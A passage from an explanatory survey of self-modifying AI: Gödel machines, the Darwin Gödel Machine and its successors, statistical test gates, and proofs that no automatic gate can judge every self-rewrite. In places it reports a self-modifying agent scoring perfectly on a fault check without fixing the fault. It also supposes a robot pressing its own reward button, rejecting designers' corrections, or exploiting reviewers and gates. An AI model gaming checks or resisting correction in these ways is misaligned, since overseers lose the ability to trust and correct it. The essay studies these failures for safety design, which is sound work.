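Adding such axioms can also make an existing mistake worse. Solovay's example of a consistent but unsound system is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If this is T0, then T1 adds that whatever T0 proves is true. T1 therefore proves that T0 is consistent, and so that Peano arithmetic is too. This contradicts the false axiom, so T1 is inconsistent.

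Weaver finds a similar failure in his own method. If he starts from the same unsound system, the enlarged system remains consistent but proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Since every statement follows from "0 = 1", every statement is then assertible, and his rule would allow the agent to do anything. His guarantee against this requires the original axioms to be true. A false axiom about the floor wouldn't necessarily make every statement assertible, but it would remain an axiom.

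### Trust without a proof of soundness

Ahrenbach avoids Löb's theorem by changing the logic of belief. Several standard logics include *positive introspection*, the principle that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. This principle corresponds to line 5 in the proof of Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach shows that a logic with positive introspection becomes inconsistent for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences if the logic also requires beliefs to be consistent or knowledge to be true.

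Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection. One of them has a milder condition, that an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. Line 5 then fails, and so does the proof. This may suit people, who often don't know what they know. But for a Gödel machine, line 5 expresses a computer's ability to check proofs, which the machine needs. Ahrenbach also has no theorem about when an agent may approve a successor.

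*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that use incomplete arguments to estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true. For any finite set of the axioms of set theory, set theory can prove that the set is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof always exists. It can't prove that all its axioms together are consistent, but an estimator could conclude from these facts that they almost certainly are. The estimator could lower its estimate if it later found a contradiction, whereas a machine with a soundness axiom can't withdraw the axiom so easily. The paper describes this kind of self-trust as plausible but doesn't prove that an estimator could achieve it.

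Demski and colleagues study agents that maximize expected utility instead of requiring proofs. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Under several assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Suppose a warehouse robot can rewire itself on Monday to take a particular aisle on Tuesday. The north aisle is worth 30 points and the south aisle 40. The theorem assumes that rewiring itself to take an aisle is worth exactly as much as taking that aisle with its code unchanged, so rewiring is worth at most 40. It also assumes that the robot expects its own choice on Tuesday to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could fix on Monday. Leaving the code alone is then worth at least 40, so the robot has no reason to rewire itself.

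The result depends mainly on the assumption about Tuesday. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Their theorem also assumes that the robot's decisions don't interfere with each other in certain ways, and that each modification changes only one decision. The theorem doesn't show whether 30 and 40 are the right values, and a robot with a mistaken utility function would have just as little reason to change it.

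*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about Tuesday. If the robot underestimates the value of its future choice by 2 points, it may prefer rewiring, but by no more than 2 points. The paper also proves that, under further conditions, the average preference for self-modification shrinks towards zero in agents that learn from experience. In one version, the agent has to keep trying every combination of actions for ever, though less and less often.

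This standard is an average, so it can miss rare mistakes. A robot that wrongly preferred to rewire itself at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still meet it, even though one permanent change might be enough to ruin the robot. Demski and colleagues also note that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences in finite time.

Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes his current model, in which one learning process represents human science and philosophy and another represents progress in AI. He asks when the first should trust the second. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

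## Replacing proof with testing: from the success-story algorithm to the Darwin Gödel Machine

A program can also judge a change to itself by trying it, measuring the results and undoing the change if they are worse. A procedure that accepts or rejects rewrites based on measured performance is called a *test gate*. Schmidhuber worked with one in the 1990s, before he proposed the Gödel machine, and most programs now named after the Gödel machine also use one.

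### The success-story algorithm

In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed a learning program that runs continuously and is never reset. It chooses each instruction according to a set of probabilities, and some of the instructions change those probabilities. The program therefore learns by changing itself, including how it makes later changes.

The *success-story algorithm* has a program undo earlier changes to itself if its reward per step has not increased since it made them (Schmidhuber, 2011, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*). The program keeps its changes in a stack with the newest on top. At each check, it calculates its average reward per step since it started running and since each surviving change. If these averages don't rise from the oldest starting point to the newest, the program undoes the newest change and checks again.

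Suppose the program has collected a total reward of 50 by step 100. It made one change at step 40, when the total was 10, and another at step 80, when the total was 40.

| Starting point | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Change at step 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Change at step 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

At step 100, the average reward per step is 0.5 since the start, 0.67 since step 40 and 0.5 since step 80. The average since step 80 is lower than the average since step 40, so the program undoes the change it made at step 80 and keeps the one it made at step 40. But if no more reward arrives, the averages since the start and since step 40 will both have fallen to 0.25 by step 200, and the program will undo the earlier change too. Early changes affect which later changes the program makes, so a change that looks good at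 first may still turn out badly. A Gödel machine has to prove in advance that a change is worth making, whereas the success-story algorithm keeps measuring reward after the change is made.

The success-story algorithm can correct an error that a proof requirement would leave in place. In the earlier warehouse example, a false axiom about dry floors led the robot to drive faster, which lost it 13 points a day, and the same axiom stopped it from slowing down again. With the success-story algorithm, the robot would undo the change after its reward per step fell, without needing to know anything about floors.

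The robot also couldn't identify why its reward had fallen. If orders fell after Christmas, it might undo a useful change, and a busy week could lead it to keep a harmful one. According to Schmidhuber, the program learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. This helps with random variation, but a slow trend in the environment could still skew the results.

Undoing a change restores the program but not the world, so anything the robot broke stays broken. The measure of success is also as hard to correct as before. The reward comes from outside, and the rule for undoing changes belongs to a framework around the self-changing code, so the program can't simply rewrite either. But if the robot learned to press its own reward button, the algorithm would keep that change. It would also undo any correction that sent the robot back to packing orders, because the robot's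 reward would fall.

### Sleight and the attempt to build a proof-based machine

Between 2011 and 2013, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementing a Gödel machine at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA. In the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink describes a design in which a separate scheduler divides running time between the problem solver and the proof searcher. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

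Modern programming languages make it difficult for a program to modify itself because they deliberately hide its inner workings. Programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save memory, but it led to many errors, and memory later became cheap. Steunebrink therefore built a system called Sleight, which runs programs on a simulated computer. A program in Sleight can read and change its own source code, its variables and its list of unfinished operations as it runs. It can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the simulated computer.

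Sleight also lets a program choose when to inspect itself. Steunebrink contrasts this with a machine that can change anything about itself, but only at two o'clock every night. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself.

Earlier systems of this kind used a "reflective tower" of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs inside another, and a program can change the rules it runs under by changing the interpreter directly above it. In theory the tower has no top, so nothing finally determines what the machine as a whole will do. Sleight has only one interpreter and replaces the others with a stack of saved states. Steunebrink calls this design a "reflective bungalow". It suits a Gödel machine, whose axioms have to state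 exactly how each step of the computation follows from the last.

Steunebrink thought the problem of inspecting a running program at any time had been solved, but he was still working on describing Sleight's rules in a form that a program written in Sleight could reason about. He mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle and didn't know how well automatic provers would perform. Provers usually assume that their subject stays the same while they work. In a Gödel machine, the prover would be part of the running program it was reasoning about, and it would have limited time and memory. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as "elusive" until powerful language models arrived, and the systems it then lists don't require proofs.

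Steunebrink warned that there may be "no way back" when an agent modifies its own running software, because it could disable itself. The agent could modify a copy instead, but he cautioned that a flawed and powerful copy might be impossible or unethical to stop.

He also doubted that anyone could write an ultimate algorithm, start it and sit back. He expected that people would have to raise AI systems much as they raise children, by spending a lot of time with them, testing them now and then and correcting them. With Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and others, he was building AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program. He kept working on the Gödel machine as a hedge. The main attraction of supervised growth is that the designers don't have to get everything right at the start. But the system has to let them make corrections, and a Gödel machine with the wrong utility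 function may not.

### Are the proofs still too hard to find?

The usual objection to Gödel machines is that nobody can find the proofs they need. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because, they wrote, most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial on balance.

AI systems have since become very good at writing formal proofs. In 2026 they proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and computers checked every step of some of the proofs. They can also help prove facts about software, as in Philipp's study, which is closer to what a Gödel machine needs. With such help, a Gödel machine could probably prove that a faster subroutine always gives the same results as the old one, so for rewrites like this, the difficulty of finding a proof is no longer a good objection.

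However, a target theorem also has to show that the rewrite leads to more utility over the rest of the machine's life. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for writing software. A new tool for running tests may confuse a model whose developers trained it to work differently, even though the tool seems bound to help. To prove that it helps, the machine would need axioms about how this model will respond to the tool on future tasks, so the only practical way to find out is to try it.

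Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also point to this difficulty in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They accept that formal reasoning can deal with uncertainty, but someone has to supply the probabilistic model that the proof starts from. A better prover can't do that, and it wouldn't remove the Löbian obstacle either. The old objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, because the problem is a lack of reliable premises more than a lack of proofs.

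### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can rewrite this code, called the *scaffold*, but the language model never changes.

The system keeps an archive of versions and repeats the following steps:

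1. It chooses a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few children, but every version has some chance.
2. Using a fixed set of instructions, a language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it attempted, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
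5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The child doesn't have to score higher than its parent, so the archive contains mediocre versions as well as good ones. Any of them may later become a parent.

Zhang and colleagues took most of their tests from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. To save money, they gave each new version 10 tasks at first, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and tested only the most promising versions on 200. A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on, compared with 20% for the starting agent.

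Many of the improvements were ordinary programming ideas. The starting agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, but a later version could replace a single passage. Later versions also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed or changed. They used SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

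| System | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring version as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a harmful change passes to every later version unless another change happens to repair it. Keeping only the best version isn't ideal either. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule requiring immediate improvement would have rejected both and all their descendants.

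The headline scores are probably somewhat too high, because the system picks the best of many versions on a small number of tasks. On Polyglot, the winning agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so some of the winner's lead on the 50 tasks probably came from luck or from adapting to those tasks. On the full benchmark, the winner's score was still more than double the starting agent's.

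Zhang and colleagues also tested the final scaffolds with other language models and interpret the results as evidence that the improvements are general. The SWE-bench results strongly support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the final one. On Polyglot, the same model's score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%, which suggests that many of the Polyglot improvements made up for weaknesses of the model used in the original run.

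Steunebrink's worry about irreversible self-modification hardly applies here. A version that disables itself never enters the archive, and its parent remains available. The agents also run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that lets a faulty version do little damage outside it. The system can't recover the time and money spent on a bad version, but it can undo almost everything else.

An archive would help less with programs that change themselves during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code in memory while it runs, and Live-SWE-agent, which alters its own tools as it works on a software problem. To undo such a change, the system would also need a saved copy of its state from before the change.

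The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, but they can still score well without doing what the researchers want. In a separate experiment, one variant earned a perfect score on a check for a fault without fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting problem worse with each generation.

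### Judging a version by its descendants

Unlike a target theorem, which concerns the machine's whole future, a benchmark score shows only how well a version solves tasks now. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, try to narrow this gap. They found that a version's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they propose judging each version by the scores of its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

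In the example below, version A does better on its own tests, but version B has better descendants. If a version or clade has passed s tests and failed f, the system estimates its success rate as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), which keeps the estimate near 1/2 when there are few results.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests passed | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Descendants' tests passed | 8 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
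| Estimate from own tests | 58% | 42% |
| Estimate from the whole clade | 29% | 63% |

If A and B had the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to select A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects partly at random, with more randomness for clades that have few results, so it can still select new versions.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem by Wang and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from the descendants it has produced so far. Success still means a high benchmark score, so if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, looking further ahead would make the system better at pursuing the wrong thing without correcting the benchmark.

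Later designs use the archive in other ways. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses parents in the same way but gives them more evidence. An agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, which helps it tell a recurring fault from an accident. When it fails a task, it can also study how an agent from another branch handled that task. This method raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% with the same language model throughout.

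In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) try to predict which edits will work before running them. Their system fits a formula to 96 trial edits, uses it to rank new proposals, and keeps only the four best versions it has tested. On one set of programming tasks, its final agents averaged 87.0%, compared with 85.1% when the system chose parents by the Huxley-Gödel method, but a gap that small could be due to chance. A version outside the top four can never become a parent again, which makes the archive much less useful for returning to earlier versions. The system could easily lose a low-scoring version that would have had excellent descendants.

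### Rewriting the part that proposes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed instructions to propose improvements. It can still get better at improving itself because changing its own code is a programming task, so a better programmer should also make better changes. Getting better at writing poetry wouldn't help an agent change its code in this way. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into a single program that can rewrite both.

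They first ran this system on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Then they gave the resulting programs 50 rounds to produce a good marker for a new task, marking solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. During these rounds, the researchers kept the part that makes the changes fixed so they could measure how much it had already learned.

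| What the researchers carried over | Marking accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Both parts | 63% |
| Only the part that makes changes | 62% |
| Only the part that does the task | 10% |
| Neither | 0% |

The part that makes changes had evidently learned something useful beyond the original tasks. But the zero in the last row exaggerates the difference, since the starting agent scored nothing only because its answers were in the wrong format. When both parts could change over 200 rounds, a system that started from scratch reached 61% and one with previous practice reached 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

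The programs also learned to keep notes on their own changes, which sometimes helped them correct mistakes. In one run, a version that predicted paper acceptances was right 61% of the time. Two generations later, the new version accepted 94% of the papers and was right only 52% of the time. The program recorded that an earlier change had overcorrected, then gave the next version clear criteria for rejecting papers. It could make this correction itself because it had real acceptance decisions to compare with its predictions.

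The program couldn't alter that record. Zhang and colleagues also prevented it from changing the evaluation procedure, the language model or the number of rounds, partly for safety and partly to stop it from gaming the evaluation. They note that every real system has a fixed boundary somewhere. In a preliminary experiment, they moved the boundary by letting the system change how it chose parents.

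A bad rule for choosing parents would at least show up as slower progress on the benchmark. Changing the benchmark itself would be more dangerous, because the system could raise its scores by making the tests easier and would have no other measure to detect this.

### Accepting a change only on strong evidence

Even an honest test sometimes passes a useless change by luck. If 40 useless changes each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. Wu and colleagues designed the Statistical Gödel Machine to limit this risk over the system's whole life. The designers choose a total allowance for error, such as 5%, and the system spends part of it on each test. One of their schedules gives test number k an allowance of

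5% / (k × (k + 1))

This comes to 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs.

For each test, the system freezes the current version and the proposed one, then draws fresh test items. Suppose the new version alone gets 15 items right, the old version alone gets 5 others right, and they do equally well on the rest. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 2.1% of the time. The system would accept the new version if this were its first test, because 2.1% is below the 2.5% threshold, but would reject it if this were its second test, where the threshold is lower.

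Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, in which a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, when the program accepted any change that did better on a quick comparison of eight items, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. Their own rule guarantees that this figure is at most 5% if its statistical assumptions hold. They also tried the rule on an image-recognition model, where it accepted one update and rejected the next. This test shows that the procedure works in practice, but it was far too short to measure the error rate.

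However, the system needs stronger and stronger evidence as it goes on, so it may reject many good changes. A system that rejected everything would also stay within the limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, without restrictions on the programs involved, every automatic gate must risk either accepting bad changes or rejecting good ones. The guarantee also covers less than a target theorem, because it is only that accepted changes probably improve the chosen measure, not that they are good for the system's whole future.

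Wu and colleagues point out that even if a system restores an earlier version, it may already have spent a lot of computing time on the wrong version and missed improvements it would have found otherwise. This is one of their reasons for preventing mistakes instead of relying on undoing them later.

They also keep a protected layer that no proposed change can alter. It holds the measure of success, the test data, and the record of how much of the allowance the system has used. If a new version could reset that record, it could keep taking tests until it passed one by luck. Test results don't authorize changes to the protected layer, so people have to justify any such change separately.

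### Changing the test from outside

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that current methods for automated improvement generally keep some surrounding framework fixed. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes keeping such a framework fixed deliberately. In his design, which he hasn't built, the agent can suggest changes to itself but has no write access to the evaluator, the activity log, the means of restoring earlier versions or the shutdown switch. For high-risk systems, these would run on a separate computer.

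A measure kept outside the agent is much easier for people to correct. Suppose the engineers of a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine find that their benchmark rewards working code that nobody can read. They can add a readability test, rescore the whole archive and continue from whichever version now does best. The archive may still contain a readable version that the old benchmark undervalued. Unlike a Gödel machine, the agents can't reject the corrected standard, because they don't control how they are scored.

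The engineers can do this only while every version stays inside the sandbox and away from the evaluator. They also have to notice that something is wrong, which may become harder as the system improves. Zhang and colleagues warn in their Darwin Gödel Machine paper that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex to understand. In *Hyperagents*, they warn that such systems could change faster than people can check them.

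## What any automatic gate can guarantee

If programs rewrite themselves faster than people can check them, an automatic gate has to do most of the checking. Ideally, the gate would always reach a decision, accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else. Brian Moser and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate can do this for every possible program. Designers can restore the guarantee by limiting how long each program runs and how many proposals the gate considers, but the guarantee then covers only what happens within those limits.

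### A program that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues treat a gate as a program that reads the code of the current program, p, and a proposed replacement, q, and answers yes or no. The gate is sound if everything it accepts is a real improvement, and complete if it accepts every real improvement.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, on the input 0, it eventually prints 1 and stops. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose p just prints 0, so its score is 0, and let q work as follows:

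1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, print 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, print 1.

For the first step, q needs its own code, which the recursion theorem provides, as it does for a self-printing program. The gate is wrong about q whatever it decides.

| Gate's decision | What q prints | Score of q | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts q | 0 | 0 | It accepted a program no better than p |
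| Rejects q | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

The proof works only if the gate always returns an answer. A gate could run q and accept it as soon as it printed 1, and such a gate would never make a wrong decision about a replacement for this p. But this q runs the gate, so the gate would run q, which would run the gate again, and so on for ever.

The same trick works with any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. A replacement for the warehouse robot's program could first run the gate on itself, then pack orders well if the gate rejects it and drop them if the gate accepts it.

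The mathematics is old, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, and for a fixed p the result is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate, an extreme case of a system learning to exploit its own test. The result is worst-case, showing that for every gate there is some program that defeats it, but a particular gate could still be right about every program it is actually given.

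### Searching, guessing and hiding

Designers might ask only that the gate search a list of proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any, rather than judge every proposal correctly. Moser and colleagues show that this is impossible too, even if the gate can read the code of the program that makes the list. Suppose the list is a program q followed by endless copies of p, where q prints 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise. If the search picks q, then q prints 0 and is no improvement. If it picks a copy of p or nothing, then q prints 1 and the search has missed an improvement.

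Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either. Suppose it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right about any pair of programs. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of random choices, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least a half. That program would always be right, which the first proof rules out.

The designers could also keep the gate's code secret. This makes it harder to build the program that defeats the gate, but that program still exists. An agent that sees which of its proposals succeed may learn to predict the gate without reading its code.

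### What a proof gate has to miss

A gate that rejects every program is sound, and one that accepts every program is complete, but neither is useful. A proof gate is a better compromise. Checking a proof takes finite time, so the check always finishes, and if the gate's axioms are true, it accepts only improvements.

The drawback is that it misses infinitely many real improvements. With the simple score above, a proof that q is better than p must show that q prints 1 and that p never does. Running q is enough to show the first part, but if p runs forever, running it can't show the second.

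Some improvements must lack a proof. Suppose every improvement had one, and choose a program q that certainly prints 1. A computer could then find out whether any given program p ever prints 1 by running p while searching for a proof that q is better than p. If p prints 1, the run shows it. If p never prints 1, then q is better, so the search finds a proof. The computer would therefore always get an answer, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer such questions for every program.

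If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, the computer could keep a list of them and the method would still work. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many. Stronger axioms would let it accept some of these, but it would still miss infinitely many others.

This argument depends on programs that can run for ever, so Schmidhuber's reply to Rice's theorem, that his machine has a limited life, is fair here too.

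### Limits on time and on the number of proposals

Suppose a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within 1,000 steps, and the gate considers only the first 20 proposals. The gate can run the current program and each proposal for up to 1,000 steps, which takes at most 21,000 steps in total, and accept the first proposal that scores higher. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate of this kind always finishes, accepts only programs with a higher bounded score, and finds one if the 20 proposals include any. (They also limit the time for producing each proposal, since otherwise the gate could wait for ever.)

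The program that does the opposite no longer defeats the gate. To do so, it would have to run the whole gate, including the gate's test of the program, within 1,000 steps. It runs out of time and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it. But with more time, the program would finish running the gate, get a rejection, and print 1. By the original score, which has no time limit, the gate has still missed an improvement.

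The method also works for an agent that interacts with its surroundings, if the gate can calculate exactly how those surroundings respond. The designers must supply the probabilities, and the number of possible actions and observations must be limited. Even then, with 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, the gate might have to work through 10²⁰ histories. If the designers supplied the wrong probability of a wet floor, the score would be wrong even though the gate made no error in calculating it.

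### Five updates that halve the true score

A bounded score causes a different problem when a program changes many times. Suppose a program has ten tasks, and the gate stops each test after one minute. The bounded score counts the tasks the program gets right within the minute, and the true score counts all the tasks it would eventually get right. The first version gets every task right but takes two minutes on each. Each update then makes the program fast at one task but makes it fail another.

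| Version | Right within a minute | Right after two minutes | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each one raises the bounded score, so no deception is needed. The test ends after a minute, so a correct answer that takes longer counts the same as a wrong one, and the gate has no record of what the program loses. Moser and colleagues give this construction for any even number of tasks, and the true score always falls by half.

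A second test with a three-minute limit would reveal the loss, because the slow answers would count. The original would score 10 and the latest version 5. Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating them with a longer one. Engineers could then go back to the original if they had kept it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does. Nobody yet knows how much a program could lose between long tests if it learned when to expect them.

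A longer time limit exposes only the losses that the shorter limit hid. It doesn't fix a test that rewards the wrong behavior, such as pressing a button, because the program can use the extra time to press it more.

### Asking a person

The theorems don't apply to a gate that relies on a person's decision, because a program can't run the person inside itself. Moser and colleagues take from this that designers can base some decisions on information from outside the automatic loop. They don't show that people would decide well. A tired reviewer could approve a change that a simple test would have caught, and a program that could predict the reviewer accurately might exploit them much as it would exploit an automatic gate.

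### Classifiers and verifiers

Even if no program tries to defeat it, a gate that relies on imperfect evidence will make mistakes, and these add up over many changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares two kinds of gate over a million proposed changes. A *classifier* estimates from measurements whether a change is safe, while a *verifier* accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. By Scrivens's calculation, a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier. Scrivens counts these as improvements, although a safe change need not make the program better.

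The figure of 87 comes from a simple model. The measurements give each change a rating, and the classifier accepts changes with ratings above a threshold. The ratings of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves of the same width, and the average safe rating is one standard deviation higher. If the classifier may accept only one unsafe change in a million, the threshold has to be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe rating. That is about 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe rating, so the classifier accepts only about 87 safe changes in a million.

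The result depends heavily on the gap between the two averages, as the same formula shows.

| Gap in standard deviations | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 2 |
| 1 | about 87 |
| 2 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |

In three simulated robots, Scrivens measured gaps of only 0.06 to 0.09, so even 87 may be too high. But better measurements could widen the gap, and the limit disappears if safe and unsafe changes don't overlap. The limit also matters less for a system that makes only a few changes.

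The verifier starts from a program that people already know is safe by some margin. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle, and changing its settings by one unit moves the path by at most 10 centimetres. Every program whose settings are less than 3 units from the original's is safe, so the verifier only has to measure how far apart the settings are.

Like a classifier, this rule gives a yes-or-no answer. The limit doesn't apply to it because Scrivens's theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere, which is false within those 3 units. A classifier that received the distance as one of its measurements could apply the same rule. The verifier's advantage comes from the knowledge that a whole region is safe, which somebody has to establish first.

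The two gates also handle changes of different sizes. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports that the verifier passes about half of all changes only when they are some 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers received. At the classifiers' size, fewer than one in a million would pass. If 500,000 small changes all went in the same direction, they would add up to about 17,000 large ones, still far more than 87. But random changes would largely cancel out. The program would also soon reach the edge of the safe region, where it would need a full safety check before the verifier could continue.

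In Scrivens's experiments, all 18 classifiers, including a neural network that had classified all its training examples correctly, accepted some unsafe changes. The verifier accepted none in most tests. However, it relied on an estimate of how strongly a change in settings could affect the robot's behaviour. In one run from a set of five with a simulated arm and obstacles, it accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

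### What counts as safe

For networks with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens replaces the estimate with a proven limit, so the verifier can't accept an unsafe change. But "safe" here means safe in a fixed list of situations, such as 100 pairs of starting points and targets. The proof wouldn't cover the warehouse robot if it had to take a route that wasn't on the list.

The definition of safety was even narrower when Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after some extra training. All 50 test changes inside the verifier's region were safe by this definition, and the verifier could accept about 35% of safe changes. But perplexity doesn't measure whether text is harmful, so a model that fluently explained how to break into a house could also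 have passed.

The test is also only weak evidence that the verifier's formula works for language models. If 5% of the changes in the region had been unsafe, a sample of 50 would still have had about an 8% chance of containing none. Scrivens also cut the region's radius from the formula's value of about 97 to 2.53, so the test didn't cover most of the changes that the formula would have allowed. Even outside the smaller region, only 8 of 100 changes were unsafe.

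For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens used a more relevant definition of safety, based on how the model responded to prompts that tried to make it misbehave. The verifier accepted small changes without running the prompts, but the model had to pass a full check whenever it left the safe region. Scrivens did one run with 10 prompts and another with 50 covering five kinds of attack.

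| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted without a full check | 79% | 75.5% |
| Full checks | 42 | 49 |
| Full checks that the model failed | 0 | 20 |
| Safe at the end, by that definition | Yes | No |

Scrivens concludes that the verifier works with any definition of safety, and it accepted about the same share of changes in both runs. But engineers who used only the 10 prompts would have seen a perfect record, with no sign from the verifier that their definition was too weak.

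### The standard as an input

Gates that test for improvement depend on a given standard in the same way. The statistical gate by Wu and colleagues limits the risk of accepting a change that fails to improve "a specified evaluation objective". The gate in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) allows a few mistakes so that it can accept more good changes. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that make a system worse by more than a chosen amount.

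Gao and colleagues tested their gate on systems that answer questions and write programs. When a simple gate accepted every change that scored higher on a sample of tasks, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were inferior. With their gate, the average was 2.78%. "Inferior" here means a lower average score on the same kind of task, so the gate can't detect a mistake in the scoring.

Even the perfect gate that Moser and colleagues prove impossible wouldn't help the warehouse company. It would have to let the robot press its own button, because that really is an improvement by the robot's mistaken score, and reject the designers' correction, because by that score it isn't.

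Zhang and colleagues make the role of the standard explicit in their July 2026 paper on self-referential introspection. They describe a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor, which does the same. To turn this program into a Gödel machine, they replace the evaluation with a check for a proved target theorem, have a proof searcher write the successors, and add the axioms and the utility function as "read-only data". They then prove that the new program makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function, and that the two behave identically between rewrites.

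The proof works for any utility function, including a mistaken one, because both machines receive the same function. The machine can overwrite its axioms and utility function, but it uses them to judge rewrites, and no step in the model compares them with the world or with what the designers wanted.

Zhang and colleagues also extend Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem to their program. Like the original, their version requires axioms that are true, not merely consistent.

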